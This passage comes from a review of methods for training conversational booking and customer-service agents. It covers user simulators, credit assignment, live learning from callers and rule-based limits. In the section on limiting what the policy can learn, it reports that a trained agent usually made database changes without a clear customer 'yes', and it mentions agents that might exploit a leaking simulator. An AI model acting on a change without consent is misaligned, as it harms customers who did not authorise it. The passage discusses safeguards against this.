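| 40% | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

Training with missing sentences did not reliably improve performance when sentences were missing. On retail tasks, it also lowered scores by 7 to 9 points when no sentences were missing. Training on a mix of all three levels gave the best result on bookings with 40% of sentences missing, 77.8%. That is about 3 points better than training with no sentences missing, a difference within the variation between training runs. The experiment can't rule out a small benefit.

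Asking more questions didn't help much either, because the agent needed to know which missing details mattered. When the researchers told the agent that replies might be incomplete, it asked questions roughly five times as often after a missing sentence, but success barely changed. They then continued 150 conversations in which an important detail seemed to be missing, each in several ways. Restoring the customer's original words raised success by 11 points. A single request to repeat them at the right moment recovered 41% of that gain, while asking whenever anything was inaudible recovered only 12%.

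The usual training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), makes this hard to learn. The agent attempts each task several times, and GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, then gives every turn in that attempt the same credit. If an attempt fails because the date was inaudible, training also makes the agent less likely to repeat the sensible things it did before that.

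Bao and colleagues' alternative, STAGPO, compares individual turns. Before each action, the agent writes down what the task requires, what is still missing and what it has tried. The algorithm then finds turns in different attempts where the agent was in the same situation. Suppose that in three attempts the agent knows the area but not the date. In one, it asks for the date and succeeds, scoring 1 point, while in the other two it repeats a failed search and scores 0. The average is 0.33, so asking for the date gets an extra credit of 0.67 and each repeated search gets −0.33, before scaling.

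On bookings with 40% of sentences missing, the 4-billion-parameter agent succeeded 81.5% of the time after STAGPO training with the same kind of customer, and 80.8% after STAGPO training with customers whose sentences all came through. Most of this model's improvement over ordinary training therefore came from better credit assignment rather than from practice with missing sentences. The 2-billion-parameter model gained more from that practice, succeeding 76.8% of the time with it and 72.9% without it.

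All the customers were simulated, and the only difficulty was inaudible sentences. People who forget a detail, are mistaken or change their minds cause different problems.

### Training a more realistic simulator

Another approach is to make the simulated user more like a person before training the agent. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, built a simulator with 9 billion parameters in three stages:

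1. *Human conversations.* The model learned to predict the user's next message from the conversation so far.
2. *Private reasons.* It then learned from ThoughtTrace, a collection in which users explained why they had sent each message and how they reacted to the reply. The model writes a private reason first and then the message that the agent will see.
3. *Difficult behaviour.* Reinforcement learning gave it practice at many simulation tasks, including 13 behaviours found in ThoughtTrace, such as shifting the goal little by little or refusing to clarify. The reward depended on whether the behaviour appeared, came at a suitable moment, seemed natural and fitted the facts of the case. Announcing the behaviour instead of showing it reduced the reward.

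The third stage trains the simulator on behaviour that may be rare in recordings. On RealUserSim, a benchmark that compares simulated conversations with real ones, MIMESIS scored 94.0, compared with 80.6 for the best general-purpose model. Much of its advantage came from how it paced the conversation and released information.

The researchers then froze the simulator and used GRPO to train two agents, one with the simulator as the user and the other with GPT-5.5. They tested both agents in eight task environments, with nine simulated users that neither agent had trained with. The agent trained with MIMESIS scored 1.5 to 4.6 points higher with each of the nine, and averaged 29.5 compared with 26.1 for the other agent.

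A third agent also received coaching. After each conversation, another model read the simulated user's private thoughts and next message, and wrote a note on how the agent could have replied better. Training reinforced the words in the agent's reply that it was more likely to use after seeing the note. This raised the average to 31.1. The agent doesn't need the notes or private thoughts after training.

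Phan and colleagues report no test of these agents with people. The agent won with all nine simulated users, which is good evidence that it had not merely learned the quirks of MIMESIS. But all nine were language models, and some may have the same blind spots. The writing study described earlier is encouraging for MIMESIS because people preferred the assistant trained with a fitted simulator, though by less than the simulated scores suggested.

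Phan and colleagues report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded on 63.6% of τ-bench tasks with real users, but on 82% to 84% when leading general-purpose models played the customers. With simulators trained for that role, its success rate was within about 10 points of the rate with real users. However, the earlier study with 451 participants found the same 63.6% for an older agent, GPT-5.2. If the figure comes from that study, part of the gap may be due to GPT-5.5 being a better agent than GPT-5.2, and a simulator that brings GPT-5.5 down to 63.6% may be too difficult.

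### Keeping the simulator accurate as the policy changes

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, derive a bound on the sim-to-real gap that shows when a simulator needs updating. With a maximum reward of R_max per turn,

|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ R_max Σ (H − i) δᵢ

where i runs from 0 to H − 1, and δᵢ is the simulator's average error at that turn in the conversations that policy π has with real users. In an eight-turn conversation, an error in the simulator's first reply therefore has eight times the weight of the same error in its last. And because δᵢ depends on π, a simulator that was accurate for the old policy can become inaccurate as training changes how the agent behaves.

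Their own method aligns the simulator once, before training the agent, and then freezes it. On a document-editing benchmark, where a higher score means the result is closer to the target text, the untrained assistant scored 32.2. Training with an unaligned simulator lowered the score to 26.1, while training with the aligned one raised it to 34.6. On conversational mathematics, the aligned simulator's advantage was only 2.2 percentage points (91.5% against 89.3%), which is less than the variation between runs.

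Although the method is meant to align a simulator with people, the conversations used for alignment came from a larger language model playing the user. The results therefore show that a simulator can usefully learn from a better one, but not how closely either resembles real users.

*EAU* (2026) describes a method that revises the simulator during training. A separate program, called a meta-agent, examines the agent's conversations and training statistics, and can then edit the simulated user, the task environment and the training settings. For example, if the simulated user starts leaking answers, the meta-agent can change that user's instructions before the agent learns to rely on the leak. But the reported gains are on simulated benchmarks, and the training records contain no information about people. The meta-agent can therefore correct clearly faulty behaviour, but it can't determine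 from these records how often real callers hang up.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* suggests ways to keep a fitted simulator close to the evidence. One is to start from part of a real conversation and simulate only the next few turns, so errors have less time to build up. Another is to have the simulator indicate when it is uncertain. Developers can also release the trained assistant, record how people respond to its new behaviour, and refit the simulator before the next round of training.

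Even a small round of this kind can correct a large error. If the long booking policy takes 20 real calls and callers have a 5% chance of hanging up at each turn, the calls will contain about 135 turns and 7 hang-ups. The estimated hang-up rate is then 5% per turn, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 11%. The short policy is better at any rate above 1.1%, so retraining with any rate in that interval would favour shorter conversations.

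### Learning directly from callers

In two Cambridge trials, researchers trained dialogue policies without a simulator. Conventional algorithms needed at least 100,000 conversations to train a dialogue policy that tracked its beliefs about the caller, far more than researchers could collect from people. The Cambridge systems needed about a thousand or fewer, because they used a Gaussian process to apply what they learned in one situation to similar ones.

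In Q-learning, a success in one state doesn't directly change the estimate for a similar one. A Gaussian process assumes that an action has similar values in similar situations. A formula called the kernel determines how strongly two situations are related. With the later trial's settings for continuous features, and d as the distance between two situations, the kernel is

k(d) = 16 exp(−d²/50)

Suppose the system starts with an estimate of zero for some action, with a standard deviation of 4, and then observes a total reward of 12. Rewards vary a great deal from call to call, so the settings include a noise variance of 25. If the system observed the total directly, its new estimate at distance d would be 12 × k(d)/(16 + 25):

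| Distance from the observed situation | New estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| 2.5 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| 15 | 0.1 | 4.0 |

After one call, the system has therefore learned almost as much about a similar situation as about the one it encountered, and almost nothing about a very different one. The actual algorithm uses the rewards at each turn, but shares evidence between situations in the same way.

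The standard deviations also let the system explore by Thompson sampling, which some health apps use. An action that has repeatedly turned out badly has a low estimate and little uncertainty, so the system seldom tries it on another caller.

*On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction* (Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues, 2011) trained a policy on live calls, starting with one that chose at random. Paid callers looked for pubs, bars and restaurants in Cambridge, and pressed 1 or 0 at the end to indicate whether they had succeeded. After 680 calls, the policy did about as well as one trained to convergence on a simulator, but the early service was poor. One caller asked for a pub that had TV and allowed children, and the system confirmed a search for a French restaurant while the caller was saying goodbye.

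Callers' ratings became less useful as the policy improved. Among calls that had not fully completed the task, callers rated 26% positively with the random policy and 68% with the simulator-trained policy, perhaps because people are less likely to notice a missing detail when the system behaves sensibly. In simulation, giving the algorithm a wrong reward 30% of the time harmed learning much more than frequent misunderstandings of the caller did.

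Gašić, Breslin and colleagues, in *On-line Policy Optimisation of Bayesian Spoken Dialogue Systems via Human Interaction*, therefore changed the reward in their 2013 trial. The system learned from a call only if the caller's rating agreed with an automatic check of the task, which was true of 1,081 of the first 1,274 calls. It was also a more complex system, describing each situation with 129 features instead of four. The researchers then tested three versions with people:

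| Training | Test calls | Success | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 real calls | 410 | 96.8% | 13.4 |
| 10,000 simulated calls | 400 | 93.5% | 12.5 |
| 100,000 simulated calls | 397 | 91.2% | 11.6 |

The version that learned from people did significantly better than both others. The researchers suggested that the longest simulated training might have overfitted, but the fall from 93.5% to 91.2% could easily be chance. The success rates also seem to come from callers' own ratings, which the earlier trial had shown to be generous. Training and test callers both came from Amazon Mechanical Turk and followed set tasks, so the advantage might be smaller with people calling for their own reasons. Neither trial included a hand-written policy.

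Training a policy in a simulator and then letting it keep learning from real callers could spare the first callers the random stage, but these trials did not test that combination. The method would need changes to train a language-model agent. The 2013 system chose among 16 actions and had a ready-made measure of how similar two situations were, whereas a language model can write almost any sentence.

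### Limiting what the policy can learn

The remaining approach is to give the algorithm fewer ways to go wrong. A rule can list the permitted actions A(s) in each state s, so that the policy chooses the best of those:

π(s) = the action a in A(s) with the highest Q(s, a)

In the flight-booking study, a limit of two slots per turn would have stopped the learned policies from opening with four questions at once. It would also have cut the number of actions from 256 to 67 and the number of state-action pairs from 20,736 to 5,427, so each pair would have received more training. But callers who could answer three questions at once would have had slightly longer calls.

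Rules are especially useful where the reward doesn't account for a danger. Bao and colleagues' trained agent usually went ahead with a change even when the customer's "yes" was inaudible. A rule that blocks database changes until the agent has received a clear "yes" would prevent this however the agent was trained, though designers can only write such rules for mistakes they foresee. The rule works best if it also applies during training, because otherwise the agent may learn a strategy that depends on the blocked action.

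A developer can also limit learning to a prediction and let a fixed controller make the decision, as Fugu does with download times. In the booking system, a model could learn the probability p that it has heard the destination correctly. If a wrong booking costs 20 points and a confirmation costs 1, the controller should confirm when

(1 − p) × 20 > 1

or whenever p is below 0.95. Developers can check p against recorded calls, by seeing whether about 90% of the destinations with a p of 0.9 were right. They don't need a simulator for this, but the system can't discover a strategy that the controller doesn't already contain.

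With a fallback, the system follows the rule unless there is strong evidence that the learned policy's choice is better. For example, it might require the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval for the difference to be above zero. Suppose the system estimates that skipping a confirmation is worth 2 points more than the rule's choice. If the standard error of that difference is 3 points, the lower end is 2 − 1.64 × 3 = −2.9 points, so the system follows the rule. If data from more calls reduce the standard error to 0.8 points, the lower end is 2 − 1.64 × 0.8 = 0.7 points, so the system skips the confirmation.

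A Gaussian process provides the uncertainty estimate this calculation needs, although the Cambridge systems used it for the opposite purpose, to try uncertain actions more often. The estimate can be too low. In simulated training, the 2013 system settled on a poorer policy until the researchers increased its standard deviations. A fallback is also unreliable if all the data came from a simulator. After 100,000 simulated calls in which nobody hung up, a policy could have very low estimated uncertainty about long conversations and treat them as safe, so the system would never fall back to the rule.
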